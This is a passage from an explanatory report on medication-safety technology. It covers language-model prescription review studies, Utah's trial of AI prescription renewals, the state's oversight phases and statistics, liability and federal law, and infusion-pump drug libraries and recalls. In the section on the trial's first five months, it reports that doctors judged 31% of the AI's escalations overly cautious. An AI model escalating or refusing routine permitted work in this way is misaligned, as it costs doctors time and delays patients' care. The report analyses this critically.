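MEDIC would probably miss its own misreading because it uses the same language model to read the doctor's order and the typed directions, and would read both as "daily". If the doctor makes the mistake, the order and the directions match, so comparing them would not reveal it.

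The fixed rule is the most dependable check here. It could be built into MEDIC's drug catalogue, as a required weekly frequency, or into the doctor's own software. An anomaly model might also flag the order if frequency were among its inputs. A reminder that doctors can dismiss would be too weak. The rule should hold the order until a pharmacist has confirmed the diagnosis and schedule, because some cancer treatments use methotrexate on consecutive days.

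### Language models as a pharmacist's assistant

A hospital patient's whole drug chart may hold a dozen or more orders, so reviewing it is harder than tidying the directions for one drug. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could help with such reviews in Singapore.

Researchers wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties, based on errors from hospital reports, and planted 91 errors in them. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of seven or eight cases alone and another with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had 90 minutes for each set. To score a correct answer, a pharmacist had to identify the problem and propose a suitable remedy.

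Pharmacists alone got 46% of the errors right, the model alone 51%, and pharmacists with the model 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone scored 52% and the combination 66%. Ong and colleagues present the combination as the best arrangement, but the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and with only six pharmacists, chance could easily account for them. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, published in September 2026, nevertheless cites the study as finding a significant improvement.

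Only about 35% of the problems the model flagged by itself were real, compared with 57% of those flagged by pharmacists using it, so the pharmacists evidently rejected much of its advice.

However, their accuracy on one common kind of error, unsuitable doses and schedules, fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had not been trained specifically on current dosing guidelines. Automation bias may also have contributed, as it can in experiments that give doctors deliberately bad advice, but the difference could also be due to chance. Letting the model consult the hospital's own drug guidelines did not improve its overall accuracy.

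The 2026 paper *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a cluster-randomised trial with real patients, which assigned groups rather than individual patients to use the tool or not. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these consultations and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

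Despite the good ratings, the trial found no evidence that the tool improved prescribing. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 0.86 times those in the comparison group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.55, so the tool could have done substantial good or harm. One plausible explanation is that clinicians rejected good advice too often. The Singapore pharmacists may have done the opposite with doses and accepted bad advice too often.

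Other 2026 work still relies on written cases. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Doubao on 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The bank's official answers make scoring easy, but its questions contain the facts needed to answer them, while a real chart may have an old weight or a missing diagnosis. A high score would be a reason to run a trial on a ward, but not yet to let the model approve orders.

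### Orders that no pharmacist reviews first

Autoverification, which approves orders without a pharmacist's review, usually relies on fixed conditions that pharmacists write for common, low-risk drugs. A hospital might, for example, allow a single ordinary dose of paracetamol for an adult with no recorded allergy or liver disease. If the order fails a condition or sets off an alert, it goes to a pharmacist. Vancomycin would be a poor candidate because its dose depends heavily on kidney function. A clinician has already written every order that autoverification checks, whereas the AI in Utah's trial renews the prescription itself.

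The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, permits less automatic approval of medication orders than the technology allows. *Medication Dispensing*, its published answer on the subject, rules out any blanket practice of automatically approving selected drugs. Exceptions to a pharmacist's prior review include urgent cases and cases in which a doctor or other licensed practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and giving of the drug, as can happen in an emergency department. A hospital may consider automatic approval in that setting because the practitioner is physically present.

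The commission last updated that answer in 2023 and renumbered its medication standards in January 2026. *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission briefing for hospitals on the change, said that the key concepts remained the same. If a hospital's pharmacy closes at night, the commission's *Effectively Managing Medications* requires another qualified professional to do the prior review of orders while it is closed, and a pharmacist to review all of them retrospectively when it reopens.

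Many US hospitals use autoverification, which seems to conflict with the ban on blanket approval. Some probably use it only in emergency departments. Others might argue that pharmacists have in effect reviewed an order in advance by writing the conditions it must meet. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a single dose of paracetamol, and autoverifying such orders would free pharmacists for riskier ones. But the conditions cover only the problems their writers thought of, and the commission's answer contains no general exemption for low-risk drugs.

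*Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* describes a rule-based system at a Chinese children's hospital that sorts medication orders into seven levels. It sends level 6, the complex cases where someone must weigh risk against benefit, to a pharmacist and automatically releases or blocks the rest. Level 6 makes up about 4% of prescriptions, or more than 7,000 a month. Doctors can override a block with a pharmacist's approval. The system decides whether most prescriptions go ahead, although its developers call it decision support. A pharmacist can learn of a wrongly blocked order when the doctor objects, but may not learn of a wrongly released one unless somebody also checks a sample of the releases.

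### Who answers for a mistake

Britain's General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies. Its *Position statement* (2026), published in April, holds pharmacists and technicians "personally accountable for their professional practice, even when AI is being used". They must understand a tool's limits, review its output for errors and bias, and be able to justify what they did. They must also explain to patients how AI is used in their care and seek consent where necessary. If someone complains, the GPhC may investigate whether a pharmacist failed to use professional judgement.

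Pharmacy owners have separate duties to make sure that a tool is safe and suits its intended purpose, to train staff to use it and to monitor it afterwards. The council's inspectors will look for evidence that owners have met them. These duties matter because a pharmacist who checks AI output may have no say in which tool the pharmacy buys or how many prescriptions arrive in an hour. The prosecution after Charlene Murphey's death showed how easily the last person to handle a drug can be blamed.

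The council expects pharmacists to review AI output, but it does not specify whether they must check every item before it takes effect or how many items one person can safely check. It does not assess the tools either. In the UK, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, covers many healthcare AI products as medical devices. For other products, safety depends more on the owner's checks. A small pharmacy could hardly repeat Amazon's review of 1,200 prescriptions, so it would probably have to rely on the supplier's figures.

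## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

When a long-term prescription runs out, a doctor or another licensed prescriber normally has to renew it. In Utah, an AI system now assesses some renewal requests. Doctronic, a US telehealth company, runs the system under an agreement with the state, which has promised not to enforce some of its licensing rules during the trial. At first, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the state can let the company drop this step in stages, until doctors check only a sample of renewals afterwards.

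Supporters argue that renewals take up doctors' time and that patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking drugs they need. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which oversees the trial, cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

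### How the system handles a request

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the published copy still has "draft" in its heading.

Suppose a 58-year-old man is running out of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. He opens an account, and an outside identity service confirms who he is. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and compares the name on the label with his identity. If it can't read the details or match the name, it rejects his request and gives him an email address for technical support.

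Next, the software looks up his prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription and dispensing records between US doctors and pharmacies. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise, the software asks him why he takes lisinopril, whether it is working and whether he has side effects. It also asks about his allergies, other drugs and supplements, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due.

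The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The man can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, most renewals take a few minutes. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch.

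Generative AI conducts the conversation, but the system may renew only drugs on a fixed list. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation for errors. This extra check is useful, but the reviewing model may miss some errors for the same reasons the first model made them. MEDIC's check of its own directions probably has the same limitation.

The list includes about 190 drugs, among them contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, depression and glaucoma. It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which US law restricts because people may misuse them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list also excludes pain management drugs, but the signed list includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and several other painkillers.

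### Which rules Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and let it make "regulatory mitigation agreements", which Utah Code (2024) defines as permitting a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, and for Doctronic that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The division relaxed some telehealth rules and agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. The office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

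Every renewal still carries a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this doctor as the accountable practitioner and describes the licensing standards for the professionals involved as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and acts only as the named prescriber. This promise matters little while a doctor reviews each renewal, but later it could shield a doctor from discipline for relying on the AI even if they never looked at the prescription that carries their name.

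### The three phases

The signed agreement removes prior review in three phases:

- In phase one, doctors review the AI's renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, renewals for the next 1,000 patients go straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, again afterwards.

Becker's reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI would renew drugs in that class by itself. This account omits the retrospective review in phase two, but its threshold matches a later version of the contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the trial was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in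 that group. The signed text counts patients, not prescriptions, and the two counts differ if one patient renews several drugs.

Counting by group is safer than keeping one count for all drugs, because if 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across 190 drugs, doctors would see only one or two for each drug. But the groups may be broad. The agreement's list puts paracetamol, asthma inhalers and prednisone, a steroid, in one class called "Inflammation/Pain". If the state uses these classes as its groups, 250 renewals consisting mostly of paracetamol and inhalers could end prior review for prednisone too.

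The office must approve each group's move to phase two. The signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score for the AI.

The trial was still in phase one in May 2026. In its published answers as of 24 October, the office did not mention a move to phase two. It gave the trial's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said it would decide on any continuation, but did not announce one. Counted from the last signature, the 12 months ended on 24 October, so it is unclear whether Doctronic's permission continued. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the published answers allow up to two extensions.

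### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results Utah released for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new blood tests. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

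For every 1,000 requests, those percentages give the following numbers.

| AI's decision | Doctor agrees | Doctor disagrees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The 65 renewals that doctors questioned matter most for safety. Without prior review, they would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone obtained the missing information. Most of those patients might have come to no harm, since a kidney test requested by a doctor can turn out normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, describes the disagreements analysed up to then as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The 87 unnecessary escalations took up doctors' time but are much less dangerous, and the office said it was in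 no hurry to reduce them.

The AI looks less impressive at detecting requests that need a doctor. The doctors judged that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more attention. The AI correctly escalated 193 of these, a sensitivity of about 75%, but would have renewed the other 65.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, and the company reported them to the state. The physicians judged each request on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician could agree on a renewal that was wrong. Automation bias could also raise the agreement if physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding.

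According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is mildly reassuring, because doctors often differ over whether a patient needs another test. But it doesn't address missing information, which can mislead two doctors as easily as one. The slides also list an independent evaluation, which was only beginning, and plans for outsiders to validate Doctronic's data.

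TechTarget reports only percentages, not the number of requests, so the precision of the results can't be calculated. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would run from about 86% to 94% if there were 250 requests, and from about 77% to 97% if there were 50.

Doctronic's earlier evidence came from 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company compared its AI with clinicians. It reported that their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Renewing a heart drug for someone who has taken it for years raises different questions, such as whether the dose still suits the patient's kidneys. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of the company, told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Neither the urgent-care study nor the five-month results support that claim.

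### What 250 cases can show about safety

In the status report, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that an outside test of deliberate misuse had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

If doctors and patients report no serious harm after 250 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 per 1,000 renewals, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the true rate is *p* per renewal, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 renewals is (1 − *p*)^250, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.2%.

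A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit for an event's true rate at about 3/*n* if the event has not happened in *n* cases. The limit is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.24%, or roughly one in 400, for 1,250 cases, the original total for phases one and two. The true rate may be far lower than either limit, but the trial would not have shown this.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every serious harm. Doctronic must report a bad outcome only if it learns of it, and a patient who has a bleed two months later may go to a hospital that has never heard of the company, so Doctronic may never find out.

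Prior review also makes it hard to tell how safe the AI would be alone. In phase one, doctors should stop dangerous renewals before patients take the drugs, so an absence of harm would show only that the AI and the doctors are safe together. To assess the AI itself, the state needs to count the renewals that could have caused serious harm if a doctor had not intervened. Doctronic's risk ratings of disagreements are a step towards this, but the company produces them itself.

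In phase three, doctors would read at most 10% of renewals. At the rates from the first five months, 1,000 requests would produce 720 renewals, 65 of them questionable. Doctors reading a 10% sample would see 72 renewals, including on average six or seven of the questionable ones, and would miss the other 58 or 59. Those six or seven would be enough to show that the AI often renews prescriptions without the necessary tests.

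Rare errors are harder to detect. If five of a month's 1,000 renewals were dangerous, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a 5% sample about 77% of the time. The 10% sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous renewal only if there were nearly 30 in the month. Doctors could use their time better by reviewing more renewals for riskier drugs and fewer for hay fever tablets.

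### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board, which advises the licensing division, complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use. Its main objection was that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a prescriber should check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and decide whether the drug still works. The board warned that without this assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

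The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026). The division and the AI office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. They replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, that the AI had to ask about the matters the board had listed, and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They also objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting, and invited the board to review the trial's data and future proposals.

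This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't meet the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients could start taking the drug before any doctor had seen the renewal. The board, however, compared the AI with a careful doctor, and ordinary renewals often fall short of that standard. The May memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of recent tests. The state would need to compare the AI's renewals with those of such a clinic to find out whether the AI does better or worse, but the agreement does not provide for a comparison group.

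The board has gained some influence since then. It set up a working group on AI in 2026, and the office now presents proposals for new clinical trials to that group before approving them.

### Health records and riskier drugs

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted in its memorandum that a dispensing history is much less informative than a health record. For the man taking lisinopril, it would show that he had collected his tablets every month, but not that a recent blood test had found failing kidneys or that a hospital doctor had told him to stop taking them.

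The office considered three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic had obtained the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient had agreed to a free video or telephone appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend these steps but let the patient decline both and give a reason. Option C would change nothing. The office recommended Option B.

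The memorandum argues that a strict requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It adds that other services renew prescriptions with little information. In Utah, for example, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. But the memorandum acknowledges that such comparisons have limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and changes in test results matter most in long-term illness.

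The office's other main argument was that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and calls for laboratory results before Doctronic renews several other listed drugs. Option A would therefore add more safety than the office acknowledged, at least for these drugs. A better rule would require a record or an appointment when a test result could change the renewal decision, and leave both optional for drugs such as antihistamines.

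The memorandum does propose tighter rules for some drugs:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, should come off the list.
- Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of clopidogrel, which prevents clots in a different way, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" should go to a doctor. The first refill should last 30 days, and the patient should see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
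- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at 60 days and then every three months.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at 90 days.

Under these rules, a doctor still makes part of the decision after prior review ends. The rules also limit how long a mistake can continue, including for patients the random sample misses.

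The office later confirmed that the state had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from the list. The slides for the board mention improved requirements for health records and a clearer process for certain drugs, without details.

### Who pays if a patient is harmed

In its public terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would usually be $200, which is very little for someone who has had a serious bleed.

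In the memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the trial. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that makes doctors liable. Becker's reports that the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance or insure themselves.

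TechTarget describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford University found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption and faces less scrutiny than it did at the start. Under Utah's agreement, the office's director can give written approval for amendments to Doctronic's proposal, in consultation with the licensing division. This makes it easy both to add safeguards and to widen what the AI may do.

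### Whether federal law permits it

Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither federal nor state law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it has prescribed it or authorised the refill. The argument against the trial is that the AI has no licence, because Utah only promised not to punish unlicensed practice, which does not amount to granting a licence.

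Supporters argue that states decide who may practise medicine, and that a licensed doctor is responsible for each of these prescriptions. The office says a doctor approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol that doctors have set for the AI. Clinics already use similar protocols to let nurses and pharmacists handle routine renewals.

The argument in favour is strong in phase one, because a doctor approves each prescription, but weaker in phases two and three. Unlike a nurse following a protocol, the AI has no licence to lose, and the state has agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name the AI uses. The courts would have to decide whether a protocol would be enough.

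A separate dispute concerns whether the software is a medical device, which would give the FDA authority over it. The agency told Politico that the matter was outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or decide later that the technology needs its authorisation. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, has said the state is handling its own part and the FDA will work out its position. The trial can continue while the FDA does not intervene, but this does not settle whether the trial is lawful.

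### New approvals in October 2026

Utah had already let a second company, Legion Health, test AI renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. On 5 October 2026 it announced three more clinical trials. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI that closely resembles Doctronic's. The system checks a patient's identity and Surescripts record, screens for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts, and renews existing prescriptions for stable adults. In another trial, Expect Fitness uses AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists review at first.

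The third, by Nolla Health, goes further because its AI can prescribe a drug that the patient has never taken. Doctronic's AI starts from a doctor's earlier decision about the patient, while Nolla's has to assess the patient's acne, partly from a face scan, and choose a treatment.

The possible harm is smaller than with a blood thinner because Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules block patients or escalate their cases if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Boyd as calling acne "comparatively low risk".

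Nolla's founder, Luis Wenus, announced that the AI could now make the prescribing decision itself, but two independent doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that this stage lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients. Doctors then review prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and later check at least 10% each month. They must also review every reported adverse event and clinical disagreement.

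The published conditions are stricter than those in Doctronic's signed agreement. Before Nolla can move to retrospective review, doctors must agree with its AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any patient whom the fixed rules should have stopped. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that threshold. A severe adverse event would also restore prior review of every prescription.

Even so, the second condition may prove little if few such patients apply. If 300 people used the service, ten of them were pregnant and the AI stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The rules also depend on patients' answers, since a face scan will not show pregnancy. Nolla could test this part of the system more thoroughly with hundreds of invented patients before it treats real ones.

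Utah is also bringing in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The AI office wants them to examine new proposals and check companies' claims during trials. This would address the main weakness of the Doctronic results if the evaluators see the underlying cases and publish their findings.

Nolla's trial also makes the federal question harder, because there is no earlier prescription for the AI to extend. Congress could settle the question by passing the Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. The bill would let AI count as a prescriber if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology, so Utah's permission alone would not be enough.

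## Infusion pumps and computer-controlled insulin

An error on an infusion pump can harm a patient within an hour because the pump delivers the drug straight into a vein, while an error in a renewed prescription may take weeks to do harm. Smart pumps reduce this risk with the dose limits in their drug libraries, which are fixed rules, not AI. Computer-controlled insulin goes further because software calculates the dose and, in some systems, also gives it.

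### How a drug library works

The hospital's pharmacists write the drug library and load it onto the pumps. Each entry gives a drug's name, its concentration in the bag, the dose unit and the dose limits, which may differ for adults and newborn babies. The nurse picks an entry and types the dose. Before starting, the pump converts the dose into millilitres per hour and compares it with the limits.

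Infusion pumps can have soft limits, which a nurse can override, and hard limits, which a nurse cannot. Some pumps also give a rate-change warning when the nurse speeds up or slows down a running infusion by more than a set percentage in one step.

The nurse can also bypass the drug library by switching to "basic mode", in which she enters a rate in millilitres per hour and the pump applies no drug limits. She can therefore still give a dose that a hard limit has blocked.

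When a pump is linked to the electronic health record, the nurse scans the pump, the patient's wristband and the bag. The record then sends the ordered drug, concentration and rate to the pump, and the nurse checks the pump's screen against the bag before pressing start. The limits in the pump's drug library should still apply to these settings.

### A tenfold heparin error

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and an overdose can cause fatal bleeding. In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders 1,000 units an hour. The bag holds 25,000 units in 250 millilitres, so the pump should run at 10 millilitres an hour and the bag should last about a day. If the nurse types an extra zero and enters 10,000 units an hour, the pump would run at 100 millilitres an hour and empty the bag in two and a half hours.

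What happens next depends on how the hospital has set up the library and whether the nurse uses it:

- With only a soft limit, say at 2,000 units an hour, the pump shows a warning. If the nurse confirms the dose, the infusion starts.
- With a hard limit at 4,000 units an hour, the pump will not start. The nurse has to look at the dose again and will probably notice the extra zero.
- In basic mode, the nurse works out the rate herself. If she types 100 instead of 10, the pump runs at 100 millilitres an hour without a warning, because that is a normal rate for a bag of saline.

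If the heparin was already running at the correct rate when she made the mistake, a rate-change warning would also appear, but she could dismiss that too.

Limits do little to stop smaller errors and mix-ups. The table shows how both limits apply to four other mistakes with the same order and bag.

| Mistake | Dose the patient receives | Library's response | Effect of a link to the health record |
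|---|---:|---|---|
| Nurse types 1,800 instead of 1,000 | 1,800 units/hour | None | Prevents it, because nobody types the dose |
| Nurse picks the entry for a bag half as strong | 2,000 units/hour | None, and the screen shows 1,000 | Prevents it if she scans the bag |
| Nurse connects the heparin to a pump set for saline at 100 ml/hour | 10,000 units/hour | None | May miss it if she swaps the bags after scanning |
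| Doctor orders 1,800 instead of 1,000 | 1,800 units/hour | None | Passes the error to the pump |

The third mistake produces the original tenfold overdose, but without an alert.

### How often nurses override pump limits

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of figures, based on 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The data cover one type of pump between 2014 and 2020, and the whole team works for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

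For every 100 infusions that used the library, the pumps produced about 33 alerts. Roughly 20 were rate-change warnings, 11 were soft-limit warnings and two or three were hard-limit blocks. Nurses overrode 97.8% of the rate-change warnings and 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings.

Many of these overrides were probably correct. Nurses often raise a drug's dose in steps until it works, and a large step can set off an alert even when the doctor has ordered it. The data did not include drug names or the nurses' reasons, so the study could not separate sensible overrides from dangerous ones. Alarm fatigue could still lead a nurse to dismiss the warning about heparin.

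Souza and colleagues found that about 3% of infusions had a "good catch", an alert that led to reprogramming. Hard-limit alerts made up only about 7% of all alerts but 68% of good catches. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of hard limits, because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, though some may have had harmless causes.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff in a neonatal unit tried to exceed a hard upper limit 160 times in three years. Reviewers examined 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. The other five may have come from staff running fluid quickly through the tubing to fill it. Some programmed doses were as much as 29 times the hard limit, so these limits can stop very large errors. Staff overrode 79% of the warnings at soft upper limits.

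Limits cannot help when nurses bypass the library. In the Baxter study, nurses ran about 4% of infusions (more than 540,000) in basic mode, and the highest share in any set of hospital data was 27%. According to *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, some hospital departments bypassed the library 34% of the time, partly because certain limits were too strict. Six intensive care units in the same review used the library for 100% of infusions after pharmacists and nurses began to receive immediate reports of infusions run outside it.

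Hospitals that used the library for at least 95% of infusions did not have a significantly lower rate of overrides than the others, so high use alone is not enough. A hospital also has to choose good limits, and it can test them before patients depend on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers turned a neonatal unit's reports of wrong infusion rates into test cases for the unit's new library. A hospital could do the same with the heparin error by typing 10,000 into a spare pump and seeing whether the pump starts.

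### The BD Alaris recalls

A pump's drug library checks the dose that a nurse enters, but the pump may not deliver that dose. The US company BD has recalled its Alaris system more than once over such faults, which can affect many patients. BD said the system was used in the care of 70% of patients receiving infusions.

On 4 February 2020, BD warned hospitals of several software and system errors in its infusion pumps, and of mistakes that staff could make when using them. The FDA (2020) classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. The faults could delay or interrupt an infusion, or make it run faster or slower than the nurse had programmed. The trade news site MedTech Dive reported that the recall covered 774,000 devices in the United States and that the FDA had linked the faults to 55 injuries and one death. The true numbers of injuries and deaths could be higher, because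 staff may blame a patient's decline on the illness instead of the pump.

The recalled devices included pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief, and some dated from 2004, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA designates BD's wide-ranging Alaris infusion pump recall as Class 1*. BD worked on software updates and planned to schedule them with hospitals instead of taking all the devices away. Hospitals could hardly have replaced so many pumps at once.

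Hardware faults led to further recalls. In August 2020, BD recalled 305,526 devices because their keypad keys could stick (FDA, 2020). Many of these may also have been among the 774,000, so adding the two figures could count devices twice. The FDA's *Becton Dickinson (BD) CareFusion 303 Recalls Alaris System Infusion Pumps* lists damaged connectors between units, loose or missing battery screws and broken hinge posts.

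The 2020 recall also led to a long hold on shipments of the pumps. By December 2023, the FDA had cleared an updated system, and BD had agreed to pay $85 million to settle claims over its disclosure of the defects (Whooley, 2023, *BD inks $85M settlement over Alaris defect disclosure claims*).

Problems continued after clearance. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (October 2026) describes faults with some of the tubing sets that connect the pump to the patient. Further tests by BD showed the pump was less accurate with these sets than the company had claimed, sometimes much less. The errors are most common at rates below 1 millilitre an hour and with doses of 5 millilitres or less. Nurses use such low rates for newborns and for concentrated drugs, where a small error in volume can matter.

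Because of this problem, a patient could receive the wrong amount even if the nurse chose the right drug and dose and stayed within every limit. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the problem by 19 August 2026, but the FDA warned that staff might not recognise the pump as the cause of a change in a patient's condition.

### Other pump recalls in 2025 and 2026

According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump could freeze if a nurse typed a rate that had two leading zeros and exceeded the library's limits. If the nurse was changing a running infusion, the freeze could interrupt treatment. The same software could overestimate the battery's charge, causing the pump to shut down without its usual warnings. In July 2026, the FDA announced another correction to Ivenix pumps, again in its most serious category, because of software and touchscreen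 problems.

Another Ivenix recall, in October 2025, involved a fault in the tubing rather than the software. FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* explains that one batch of tubing had two parts in reversed positions, which could make the pump draw blood out of the patient instead of pushing fluid in. This could cause a newborn to bleed to death. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries or deaths when it warned hospitals.

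A smaller Baxter recall covered 42 Spectrum pumps that might have the wrong software. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Recall* tells hospitals to remove them from service and check the version on the screen. A ward nurse would have little reason to check the version unprompted, so hospitals need a record of where each pump is and which software it runs.

### Two ways to control insulin

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves glucose high, which is linked to infections and longer hospital stays, while too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. The right dose changes with illness, meals and drugs such as steroids, so a fixed rate is rarely right for long.

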